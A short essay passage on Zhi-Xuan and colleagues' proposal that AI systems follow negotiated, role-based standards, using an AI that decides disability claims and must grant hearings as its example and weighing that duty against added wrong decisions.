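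Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. We expect a judge to hear both sides because that is part of being a judge, whether or not the parties enjoy it. An AI system that decides disability claims could have the same duty. Under this approach, nobody needs to calculate how much pleasure a hearing gives before requiring one. Research on procedural justice would still help people write the standard, for instance by showing that a hearing does little good when people expect the authority to be biased.

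But a standard doesn't remove the trade-off. If hearings at the agency caused 3,000 more wrong decisions instead of 300, few people would want to keep the rule, for much the same reason that Sen objected to respecting rights even during a famine. Somebody would have to decide how many errors are too many, and the people who negotiate the standard may disagree about that too.
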